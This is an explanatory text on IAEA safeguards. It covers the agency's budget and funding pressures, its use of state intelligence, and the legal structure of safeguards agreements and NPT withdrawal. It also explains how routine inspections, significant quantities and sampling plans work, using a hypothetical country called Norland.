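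The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €6 million is for buildings and other capital spending. The rest goes to six programmes, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

| Programme | 2026 (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
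| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Nuclear verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |

Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complains that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves help for developing countries to depend on donations. Safeguards take 39% of that budget, which is less than "most" but almost exactly half of what remains after administration. Many states that have no dispute with inspectors share part of the complaint. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, wants the budget to treat promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important. Any increase for inspectors therefore has to win over governments that want the money for cancer treatment or crops.

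The large payers mostly want to pay less. The Secretariat had asked for a budget that kept pace with prices, but member states agreed to "zero nominal growth", the same number of euros as in 2025. That is €51 million less over the two years than the Secretariat requested. If prices rise by 3.8% a year, the rate the Secretariat used, the frozen budget will buy about 7% less in 2027 than it did in 2025, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grows.

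### Late payment

The agency does not always receive the money approved for it. The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the budget, and both increasingly pay late. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

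The crisis was still going on in September. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times), John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two Directors General, call the delays "bullying behaviour". That may be too strong as a description of motive, because the United States has paid many international organisations late in the year since the 1980s as a result of its own budget timing. But whatever the cause of the delay, an agency running out of cash has to postpone work and has reason to be careful with the governments that can end the shortage.

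The Statute offers little protection against late payment. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' worth of contributions. Carlson and Tilemann note that this rule has so far been enough to prevent long defaults. But a large contributor can fall more than a year behind, which would cripple the agency, and still vote on the Board.

The United States has openly used its funding as leverage at least once. In September 1982 the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The Americans walked out, suspended their participation and stopped paying. They returned early the next year, after Blix confirmed that Israel remained a full member. The dispute wasn't about an inspection, but it showed later Directors General how quickly the largest contributor could cause a budget shortfall.

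### Voluntary contributions

Donations fill part of the gap between what states ask the agency to do and what they agree to fund. Voluntary contributions came to roughly €246 million in 2025, or 34.7% of the agency's revenue of €708.2 million, after falling 5.1% from the year before. For 2026 the Secretariat lists €187.6 million of programme activities that have no regular funding and will happen only if donors pay for them.

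The Group of 77 warns that relying on such money could harm the agency's independence. Carlson and Tilemann say that some governments hold down the regular budget and then pay separately for what they consider vital, which gives them more say over priorities than their votes do. They trace the practice to the Geneva Group, a caucus of mostly Western contributors that has pressed for frozen budgets across the UN system since the 1980s.

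Safeguards can depend on voluntary contributions too. When Iran signed the nuclear deal in 2015, Amano told the Board that monitoring it would cost €9.2 million a year, and he had to ask members for donations because the budget had not provided for it. States paid, but if the deal's main supporters had lost interest, the inspectors could have had a mandate from the Board without the money to carry it out.

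### Equipment and expertise

The agency could not develop all of its own instruments on this budget. More than twenty governments and the European Commission run support programmes for safeguards, the first of which the United States set up in the 1970s. They design detectors and cameras, train inspectors in working nuclear plants, and lend the agency specialists while paying their salaries. National laboratories analyse samples alongside the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf.

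States also help set the standards by which the agency judges them. To decide how closely to watch a country, the Secretariat estimates how long that country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The IAEA reports that experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret facility for these estimates, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. The agency can't easily avoid relying on states for this, since hardly anyone outside the countries that run enrichment or reprocessing plants knows how long the work takes. Eleven of the thirteen countries belong to NATO, and the other two are Brazil and Russia. Russia took part during the war in Ukraine, which suggests that technical cooperation can survive considerable hostility.

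Support programmes are also helping the agency plan safeguards for small modular reactors and other new designs before anyone builds them, while it is still cheap to move a wall or add a place for a camera.

A government that designs a camera might build in a way to deceive it, so the IAEA has independent specialists look for weaknesses in new equipment. A laboratory might distort a result, so the agency sends out samples under code numbers that hide which country they came from, and has more than one laboratory check important samples. These precautions work fairly well against sabotage, but are less useful against the slower influence a few countries have when they decide which instruments are worth inventing.

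### Information from governments

Under Article VIII of the Statute, each member "should" give the agency whatever information the member judges helpful, so members are free to choose what they share. A government with spy satellites can pass on images of a rival's territory and withhold images of an ally's.

The agency made little use of intelligence until 1991, when inspectors in Iraq found a large secret weapons programme with the help of American information. Blix then argued to the Board that inspectors needed access to intelligence as well as to sites. At a closed meeting in February 1993, he showed the Board American satellite photographs of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. They appeared to show that North Korea had disguised a nuclear waste store. North Korea objected that the agency was using a hostile state's espionage against it. But the agency's case had begun with its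 own laboratories' analysis of samples from Yongbyon, which contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium.

The Secretariat tries to check whether a document's names, dates and letterheads are right, and to compare the document's claims with its own records and commercial satellite images. Where it can, it also asks the state concerned about the claims and visits the site.

A claim about Iraq failed this test. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency letters that seemed to record a deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. The inspectors found basic errors with little more than an internet search; one letter from 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". Two weeks later the United States, the agency's largest contributor,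 invaded Iraq, partly on the basis of its own claims about Iraqi weapons.

Another claim held up. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Iran had kept nuclear equipment in a warehouse in Tehran. Amano replied that the agency did not take any information "at face value". His inspectors visited the warehouse in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, though Iran had declared no nuclear material there.

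These examples answer only part of the charge of bias. Inspectors can expose a forgery, but they cannot test information that nobody gives them. Few states have large intelligence services, and those that do choose which secrets to share, so the agency will tend to hear more about those states' enemies than about their friends. The evidence against the enemies can still be accurate, but the absence of suspicion about another state is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks.

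Relying on documents from other states can also be unfair to the accused state. From 2005 the agency questioned Iran about documents describing weapons work, many of them supplied by the United States. Iran called them forgeries and asked for copies, and in 2008 ElBaradei reported that the agency lacked permission to hand over some of them. Suppliers have good reason to protect their sources, since a document can identify the person who stole it. But a state cannot properly rebut a document it is not allowed to keep, and a government that is hiding something can make the same complaint.

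### How far Directors General have gone

Two Directors General handled the same evidence about Syria differently. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the desert. The United States did not tell the agency until April 2008 that it believed the building had been a nuclear reactor. ElBaradei criticised both countries for withholding what they knew while inspectors could still have examined the building, and Israel for bombing it first.

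Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. Syria then refused to let them return or see related places. ElBaradei kept reporting the open questions and asking for cooperation, without saying what he thought the building had been. Amano, who took over in December 2009, reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month.

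Some of the difference is due to timing, because by 2011 Syria had refused to cooperate for much longer and the staff had done more analysis. But neither the Statute nor Syria's agreement had changed. Amano chose to state a probability, whereas ElBaradei had preferred to list what he did not know, and the Board was able to act on Amano's statement in a way that it had not acted on ElBaradei's list. Neither man asked for a special inspection, though both had the power to.

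Grossi has been bolder in sending staff to dangerous places than in assigning blame. In September 2022 he led a team across the front line to the Zaporizhzhia plant and left staff there, and the agency has since published more than 360 reports on conditions at the site. He has generally declined to say who was responsible for attacks on it. Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, calls the agency's approach "practical non-intervention", according to Digges. Russia controls the plant and could expel the monitors, so the agency might lose its only independent view of the reactors if it named a culprit.

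## The agreements that give inspectors their authority

A country can belong to the IAEA without admitting inspectors. Article III.A.5 of the IAEA Statute limits safeguards to what the agency supplies and what states ask it to cover. The inspectors' powers, listed in Article XII, apply only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have requested safeguards.

States that don't belong to the agency can have safeguards, but they must repay the agency's full inspection costs. A member that resigns from the agency stays bound by its comprehensive safeguards agreement as long as it remains in the NPT. Inspectors therefore get their authority from an agreement with each state, which the state and the agency build up in stages.

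### From the NPT to a single plant

Article III of the NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the treaty gives inspectors no right of entry until a state does so. The first parties had roughly two years to do this. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970, but its agreement took effect only in May 1974. Guinea and Somalia joined decades ago and still had no agreement in force at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Neither has a nuclear industry, so the delay has probably done little harm. But a state with something to hide could delay in the same way, and the NPT has no procedure for ruling that a party has broken it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

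The Secretariat negotiates each comprehensive agreement from a model text called INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. The model itself is not binding. Norland's agreement takes effect only after the Board approves it and Norland notifies the agency in writing that it has met its domestic legal requirements, such as a vote in parliament. Either can therefore block the agreement, but the state's veto matters more in practice because the Board has little reason to reject a draft that follows its own model.

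Once the agreement is in force, neither side can amend it alone. If they disagree about its meaning, either can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose ruling binds both. But Norland cannot use arbitration to challenge a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons. The Board can also demand urgent action from Norland during a dispute. Without these limits, a state could delay the Board for years with legal arguments.

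The agreement leaves deadlines, record-keeping and much else to a second document, the subsidiary arrangements, which the two sides should try to finish within 90 days. Norland can refuse to sign terms it dislikes, but the delay would not keep inspectors out, because the agency may start work as soon as the main agreement takes effect. The subsidiary arrangements also specify "strategic points", the places where inspectors can measure or watch the material. Until those points are specified, inspectors may go anywhere that Norland's first report shows nuclear material to be. After that, routine inspections cover only the strategic points and the plant's records, which gives Norland a good reason to finish the arrangements.

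The subsidiary arrangements include an attachment for each facility. As a basis for it, Norland sends the agency design information showing the plant's layout and capacity and how uranium moves through it. The agency uses this to work out where it needs to measure. Norland can ask for a special accounting zone around a commercially secret process, and can keep its most sensitive drawings on its own premises for inspectors to read there. Again, both sides have to agree on the attachment.

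These details could decide the argument over Norland's locked storage hall. If the attachment lists the hall as a strategic point, Norland breaks its agreement by refusing to let inspectors in. If the hall is not listed, the inspectors have no routine right to enter, and the agency would probably have to request a special inspection.

### Why inspectors have narrower rights than the Statute allows

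Article XII.A.6 of the Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. Other parts of Article XII let the agency approve reactor designs and require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it. A supplier might attach such conditions to valuable material, and the founders expected the agency to act as a supplier.

INFCIRC/153 covers far more material than the agency's older model, INFCIRC/66, but gives inspectors much less freedom. Both documents use "effective kilograms" to measure a plant's importance. For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so material closer to weapons-grade counts for much more. If Norland's fuel plant processes 100 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment, its annual throughput is 100,000 × 0.04², or 160 effective kilograms.

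Under INFCIRC/66, inspectors may visit a fuel plant at any time if it handles more than five effective kilograms. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspection at Norland's plant to 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram, or 164 in total. The limit for a power reactor is 50. The agency must normally give a week's notice before inspecting the plant, although it can make some visits unannounced. INFCIRC/153 also requires the state's consent to each inspector, whereas the Statute requires only consultation.

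Comprehensive agreements also narrow the forbidden purpose, from the Statute's "any military purpose" to nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. Norland could therefore take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. It would have to tell the agency how much it was using and arrange for safeguards to resume when the uranium returned to peaceful use. The agency would have no say over the submarine programme and no right to classified information about it. While the uranium was out of safeguards, inspectors could not check that all of it had gone into the submarine.

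A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated INFCIRC/153 between June 1970 and March 1971. Much of the pressure for narrower inspection rights came from industrial states without nuclear weapons, especially West Germany and Japan. They wanted to sell reactors and fuel abroad, and feared that inspectors would interrupt production and leak commercial secrets while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states escaped both problems. They also had a strong bargaining position, because they had signed the NPT but not ratified it, and the treaty would have been worth much less without two of the countries most able to build a bomb. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

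The text reflects their concerns. The agency must avoid "undue interference" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, ask only for the minimum information it needs, and use instruments at strategic points. This was also a reasonable technical approach to declared material. If inspectors can measure everything that enters and leaves a plant, they have less need for access to the rest of it. But a secret plant has no strategic points, and the negotiators gave inspectors few practical means of finding such a plant.

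The narrower agreements are consistent with the Statute because the powers in Article XII apply only "to the extent relevant" to each arrangement. The Board could therefore accept narrower powers than the Statute allows so that nearly every state would agree to some safeguards.

### The types of agreement

There are three types of safeguards agreement. States with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to one of these, the comprehensive agreement, to suspend many of its requirements.

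| Arrangement | Which states | What it covers | When coverage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement | NPT parties without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | When the state leaves the NPT |
| Comprehensive agreement with a small quantities protocol | NPT parties with very little material and none in a nuclear facility | The same material, with reduced reporting and inspection | As above; full requirements return if the protocol ends |
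| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan | Listed plants, equipment and material, and nuclear material produced with them | On the terms of each agreement |
| Voluntary offer agreement | United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Civilian facilities that the state offers and the agency selects | When the state withdraws a facility, or on the agreement's other terms |

India, Israel and Pakistan have usually accepted safeguards because foreign suppliers required them as a condition of selling reactors or fuel. Their agreements are generally based on INFCIRC/66, under which safeguards follow the material. Plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor stays under safeguards even after the state moves it to another plant. But Pakistan breaks no treaty if it runs an inspected power reactor at one site and makes bomb material without inspection at another. An inspector may have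 wider rights inside a large Pakistani power reactor than inside a Japanese one, because INFCIRC/66 allows access to such reactors at all times.

Small quantities protocols spare countries with no nuclear industry a lot of paperwork. The original version suspended so many provisions, including those on routine inspection, that the agency had little means of checking whether a state still qualified. The Board approved a stricter version in 2005, but each state has to accept it separately. Saudi Arabia, which had spent years building a research reactor, kept the old version until 2024.

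### The exemption of the five nuclear-weapon states

The nuclear-weapon states made voluntary offers partly to answer the complaint that the NPT gave them a commercial advantage. In December 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, the United States and Britain each offered to put their civilian nuclear plants under safeguards. The other three later made offers of their own. The offers do not put the five on an equal footing with other states, because the five choose which plants to offer and the agency inspects only a few of those.

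Inspecting more facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states would achieve little, because all five already have weapons and stocks of military material outside safeguards. Even if inspectors accounted for all the material in an American fuel plant, they would learn almost nothing about the American arsenal. The money would be better spent on inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. This argument justifies the lack of inspection, but not the larger inequality that these five states keep nuclear weapons.

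Most other governments accepted the arrangement because the realistic alternative was worse. None of the five was going to disarm first or open its weapons plants to foreign inspectors. A country with no plans for a bomb gave up little by renouncing one, and in return could have its neighbours inspected. West Germany, Japan and several others also had American protection. The promises of nuclear technology and disarmament, along with the right to withdraw, made the bargain easier to defend at home. India, which faced a hostile, nuclear-armed China without a comparable protector, called the treaty discriminatory and stayed out.

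Some parties now think they got a bad deal. The legal scholar Joyner (2012) describes a growing view among Iranian officials that Western powers had denied Iran the peaceful nuclear benefits it was promised in 1970. Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement weaken that complaint. The resentment over disarmament is harder to dismiss, because many governments with clean inspection records share it.

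### Code 3.1 and who may change a rule

INFCIRC/153 requires states to provide design information for a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and leaves the deadline to the subsidiary arrangements. Code 3.1 of those arrangements originally set the deadline, normally at 180 days before the first delivery of material. By then a plant may be almost finished, and the agency has missed the chance to suggest changes or question why the state needs it.

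In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the Board adopted a stricter version, under which a state should inform the agency as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. The Board could not change existing arrangements without each state's agreement, so the Secretariat had to ask each government to accept the new wording. Iran accepted it in February 2003, six months after an exile group exposed the country's unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz.

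In March 2007, with UN sanctions increasing, Iran told the agency that it was going back to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the stricter version. The agency replied that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only if both sides agree. The agency's argument is much stronger. Article 39 is meant to let the parties update the details without amending the agreement itself, and Iran had accepted the new version four years earlier. The requirement for agreement would mean very little if a state could return to an old rule whenever it liked.

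The disagreement became more serious in September 2009, when Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, at a military base near the city of Qom. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to use the site for enrichment. The declaration was therefore about two years late under the stricter rule, but early under the old one, because the plant had not yet received any uranium. Iran said it had built Fordow because Natanz was under threat of attack. Early notice could help an enemy choose its targets, but a state hiding a weapons plant would have the same reason to keep quiet.

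Lawyers disagreed about whether ignoring Code 3.1 amounted to non-compliance. In March 2009 the agency's legal adviser said Iran's refusal to provide design information on two reactors was inconsistent with its subsidiary arrangements, but found it "difficult to conclude" that the refusal in itself broke the safeguards agreement. After the Fordow disclosure, Ford (2009), a former American non-proliferation official, argued in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* that ignoring the code was a plain violation, which the Statute required the Board to report to the Security Council. Ford predicted that the Board would not do so.

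He was right. A week later the Board described Iran's silence about Fordow as "inconsistent with" the subsidiary arrangements, but did not formally find non-compliance. The adviser's view makes it easier for a state to ignore the details of its obligations. Ford's view also has a drawback. If every breach of the subsidiary arrangements counts as non-compliance, the Board might have to report governments to the Security Council for submitting paperwork late. It would be reasonable to treat a hidden enrichment plant differently from a late form, but neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Statute specifies how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance.

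The Security Council had the power, which the agency lacked, to order Iran to apply the stricter version of Code 3.1 regardless of Iran's view of its earlier consent, and it did so in June 2010. Iran did not fully comply until it carried out the 2015 nuclear deal, and it stopped complying on 23 February 2021. The Council's order lapsed under the deal but came back into force in 2025 with the other Iran resolutions. Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement, Iran is now the only one that does not apply the stricter rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency has received no early design information on the new reactors that Iran has publicly announced.

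### What happens when a state leaves the NPT

A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state is a party to the NPT. A state must give three months' notice of withdrawal, including to the Security Council, and inspectors keep all their rights during that period. After that, their rights under the agreement end, even over uranium and plutonium the state accumulated while under inspection.

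Norland could use the right to withdraw to get most of the way to a bomb openly. It could build an enrichment plant, declare it, and let inspectors count every kilogram of uranium as it built up a stockpile. It could then give notice and, three months later, start enriching the stockpile to weapons grade. If it had kept to its agreement until then, the inspectors would have had no violation to report. Arms Control Today (2015) calls this one of the main loopholes in the non-proliferation system and argues for safeguards that would continue after a withdrawal. States would have to agree to amend their existing agreements, giving up their own option of ending safeguards by withdrawing.

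Some safeguards could survive the end of a comprehensive agreement. When a state signs one, the agency can suspend any older item-specific agreements while it is in force. If it ended, the older agreements should apply again, so inspectors might still have access to an imported reactor but not to a home-built enrichment plant. Suppliers can also include a contract clause that lets them demand their equipment back. The Security Council encouraged such clauses in 2009, but a supplier would have trouble recovering a reactor from a government that wanted to keep it.

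Withdrawal does not cancel a state's responsibility for earlier breaches, but the remedies are weak. Joyner agrees with another lawyer that the general law on such breaches applies in theory but has little practical relevance. The Security Council could order a state to keep admitting inspectors after it withdrew, if no permanent member vetoed the order.

Iran has not withdrawn from the NPT. In July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iranian officials said this suspended the safeguards agreement but did not end it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. As long as Iran remains in the NPT, its refusals to admit inspectors can count as breaches, and the Board reported it to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, according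 to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

Leaving the treaty would free Iran from the agreement, but many governments would take it as a sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament were openly debating withdrawal by mid-November. On 23 November a senior member, Ebrahim Azizi, said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by Iran's leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

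## How a routine inspection is planned and carried out

Norland's fuel plant turns about 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% into reactor fuel every year. The operator measures the uranium, Norland's government reports the figures to the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors check a sample of them. INFCIRC/153 (*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States...*, 1972) sets the rules for each step. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains how the agency's staff apply them.

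### Dividing the plant into accounts

The agency uses the plant's design information to divide it into "material balance areas". For each area, the operator measures all the uranium that goes in or out and periodically counts what is there. Norland's plant might have two. In the first, workers turn uranium gas into powder and press the powder into pellets, so the operator has to weigh and sample loose material. In the second, they assemble sealed rods into finished fuel, and an inspector can count the pieces by serial number.

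The inspectorate works out the boundaries for the facility attachment, a document that Norland can delay. Inspectors may also visit, normally with a week's notice, to check that the plant matches its drawings. Someone could remove unweighed uranium through a pipe that is missing from the drawings. Inspectors keep the right to check the design after a plant closes, until the agency confirms that the building can no longer be used to handle nuclear material.

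### The state's own books

Norland, not the agency, keeps the primary accounts. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to run a national accounting system and the agency to make "full use" of it. The agency must also take its own measurements, since otherwise it could check only whether Norland's figures add up. This arrangement saves a great deal of money, but the state being inspected produces most of the data. The agency is therefore supposed to consider how independent the national accounting system is of the plant's operator when it decides how much to inspect.

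The operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, batch by batch, and keeps the records for at least five years. Norland's nuclear authority must report each month's changes within 30 days after the month ends. If uranium leaves the plant on 1 March, the IAEA may not learn of it until 30 April. The authority also has 30 days after each full stocktaking to send a balance for the period and a list of every batch. It must report without delay any loss above an agreed limit.

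Staff in Vienna compare these reports with those from other states. If a supplier reports sending Norland 20 cylinders of uranium and Norland reports receiving 19, the staff ask both about the difference. They can request clarification of any report, but INFCIRC/153 sets no deadline for the state to answer.

Some states report late or not at all. In a June 2026 statement to the Board, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna mentioned "delay or omission of reporting" among the problems in applying safeguards agreements. The inspectorate cannot write a missing report itself, but it can withhold its assurance. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material (IAEA, 2026).

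### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

INFCIRC/153 defines the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but gives no numbers for either term. The agency's working figures are in the glossary. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount allows for material lost in processing, so it differs from the critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

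| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and other unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The significant quantity is 10 tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes for depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. For uranium enriched to 4%, it is 1,875 kg, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. About 53 significant quantities pass through Norland's plant in a year, and a diverter would have to remove nearly two tonnes of uranium to get one. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, which would be far easier to carry out of a building.

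The times in the table determine how often inspectors need to check. Detection time should roughly match conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA (2025)). By the same reasoning, the goal would be about three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium such as Norland's.

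The one-month goal may be too slow for the most dangerous material. A state that diverted highly enriched uranium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts in ten days, and the next inspection might come almost three weeks later. But the estimates assume that the state has already built a secret workshop, tested every process with a substitute metal, and made the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Few states could prepare that thoroughly without leaving other signs. The agency may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, because such a state would have to build the workshop first.

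### The cap on inspection days

The Secretariat can change a state's yearly inspection plan during the year. It consults the state, particularly about work inside the state's plants, but doesn't need its approval. The revised plan must stay within the safeguards agreement's cap, which is 164 inspector-days for Norland's plant.

Plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, have a higher inspection limit. Paragraph 80 of the IAEA's model agreement allows 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. The limit is never below 1.5 person-years, or 450 person-days. Paragraph 109 defines a person-day as one inspector having access to the plant for up to eight hours, and a person-year as 300 person-days.

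For a plant with E = 100, the formula gives 30 × 10 = 300 person-days, so the minimum of 450 applies instead. For E = 400, it gives 30 × 20 = 600. The formula gives exactly 450 at E = 225 and exceeds the minimum only above that value.

Because of the square root, the limit grows more slowly than the amount of material. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, so a plant with 400 kg has a limit of 600 person-days, or 12 for each of its 50 significant quantities. A plant with 10 tonnes has a limit of 3,000 person-days, or only 2.4 for each of its 1,250 significant quantities. This is partly reasonable, since auditing a set of books does not take 25 times as long when the quantities are 25 times larger. But small measurement errors can hide the most plutonium at large plants. The agency can raise the limit only if the state agrees and the Board finds the change reasonable.

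The budget probably restricts inspection more than the cap does. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is an average of about 11 days per location, compared with a cap of 50 for a single power reactor. Inspectors spend far more time at a few large plants than at a small store. Still, removing the cap without hiring more inspectors would change little at most sites.

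### Notice, arrival and escorts

Inspectors carry out two main kinds of inspection in Norland. In ad hoc inspections, they check the state's first declaration and, later, the material it imports or exports. In routine inspections, they compare the plant's records with its reports, verify the material itself, and look into the causes of any differences. Special inspections, which can go beyond the agreed places, follow a separate procedure.

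Norland must tell the agency in advance about any export of more than one effective kilogram, which at 4% enrichment is 625 kg of uranium. The notice should normally arrive two weeks before workers prepare the shipment. Inspectors may then come to identify the fuel and seal its containers, but they may not delay the shipment.

Norland normally gets a week's notice of a routine inspection, but notice can be as short as 24 hours for a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. The notice names the inspectors, whom the state has already accepted, and gives the areas and times of their visits.

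A week's notice gives a state time to hide some kinds of theft. Norland could borrow uranium from another plant to replace what was missing, then return it after the inspectors left. To prevent this, the agency can inspect both plants at once or make some routine visits without notice. Under INFCIRC/153, it may choose the unannounced visits at random, but it should tell the state, where practicable, the general periods in which to expect them. It must also take the plant's operating schedule into account.

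Fuel plants often use a further safeguard against last-minute changes to their records. The operator sends figures on deliveries, work in progress and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, perhaps every day. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates and compare what they find with the figures the operator submitted before it knew of the visit. The agency, the state and the operator have to agree in advance what goes into the mailbox.

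The state has several small ways to slow a visit. It must issue visas "as quickly as possible", but the model agreement sets no limit in days. Its officials may accompany the inspectors everywhere, provided they do not delay them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, so if they want to weigh a drum at the back of a store, they have to ask the operator to move it. These rules have good safety reasons, but they also make deliberate obstruction hard to prove, because one late visa or absent crane driver could be an accident.

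### Counting, measuring and sealing

The most important visit usually comes once a year, when the operator stops the plant, cleans out the equipment and counts everything. Inspectors come during the count or soon after it. They first compare the operator's records with delivery papers and Norland's reports to work out how much uranium should be there. The operator then gives them a list of every container and fuel assembly, and they count the items and check the identification numbers.

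An accurate list doesn't prove that the drums contain uranium, so the inspectors choose some at random to test. They can weigh a drum and hold a detector against it to measure gamma rays, whose energies show how enriched the uranium is. For finished fuel, they can use a device that fires neutrons into the assembly and counts the neutrons released by fission. Plutonium gives off enough neutrons by itself that inspectors can count them without firing any in. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can look for from above the pool to tell real fuel from a dummy.

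These tests are quick but not very precise, so the inspectors also collect small samples for the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf. The operator draws each sample while the inspectors watch, and they receive a duplicate. Chemists dissolve part of the duplicate and measure how much uranium it contains. One standard test uses only 40 milligrams of uranium.

Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors need to measure. If inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they can check the seal on their next visit instead of measuring the contents again. They can do the same with a reactor core that stays closed between refuellings. Cameras can show whether anyone moved material while no inspector was there. A broken seal means the agency can no longer rely on its earlier measurement, but it does not prove theft, since a worker could have knocked the seal off.

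The agency needs Norland's agreement to apply seals or install its own cameras. Norland also decides whether a camera may send its data to Vienna or inspectors must collect it in person. Norland must report without delay if the barriers around the material change unexpectedly in a way that would let someone remove it.

### How many items to measure

The agency calculates how many items to test from the number that a state would have to falsify. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty four cans and refill them with something else. The glossary gives the rule as

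n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up,

where n is the number of items to measure, N is the number in the store, d is the number the state must falsify, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them.

If inspectors pick n of the N cans at random, the chance that they leave out a given can is 1 − n/N, and the chance that they leave out all four emptied cans is roughly (1 − n/N)⁴. The rule sets n so that this second chance equals β.

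For a 90% chance of detection (β = 0.1), inspectors must measure 88 of the 200 cans, nearly three times the 32 needed for a 50% chance (β = 0.5). A 20% chance (β = 0.8) requires only 11.

Norland's uranium needs much less measuring. If its store holds 300 drums of powder, each with 25 kg of uranium that includes 1 kg of uranium-235, a state would have to empty 75 drums to get a significant quantity. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching this by measuring ten drums.

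The rule assumes that every can holds the same amount, that the state takes the same amount from each can it opens, and that the measurements are free of error. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, lists equal diversion and constant mass among the basic assumptions. A state could exploit the third assumption by taking 40 grams from all 200 cans instead of emptying four. Every can the inspectors picked would then be short, but only by 2%, which a quick test could easily miss. Inspectors therefore divide the sample among several methods, giving most items a quick test for large gaps and a few a precise measurement for small ones. The real chance of detection can still be lower than the target.

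The Secretariat chooses β, because INFCIRC/153 recommends random sampling but sets no level. The staff set the required chance of detection in their internal plan for each state, commonly at 20%, 50% or 90%. More sensitive material gets a higher level, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's training text *IAEA Sampling Plan* (2017). Leaving the choice to the staff keeps governments from bargaining down their own risk of being caught, but it also means outsiders cannot easily tell whether the staff chose a low level because the risk is small or because money is short.

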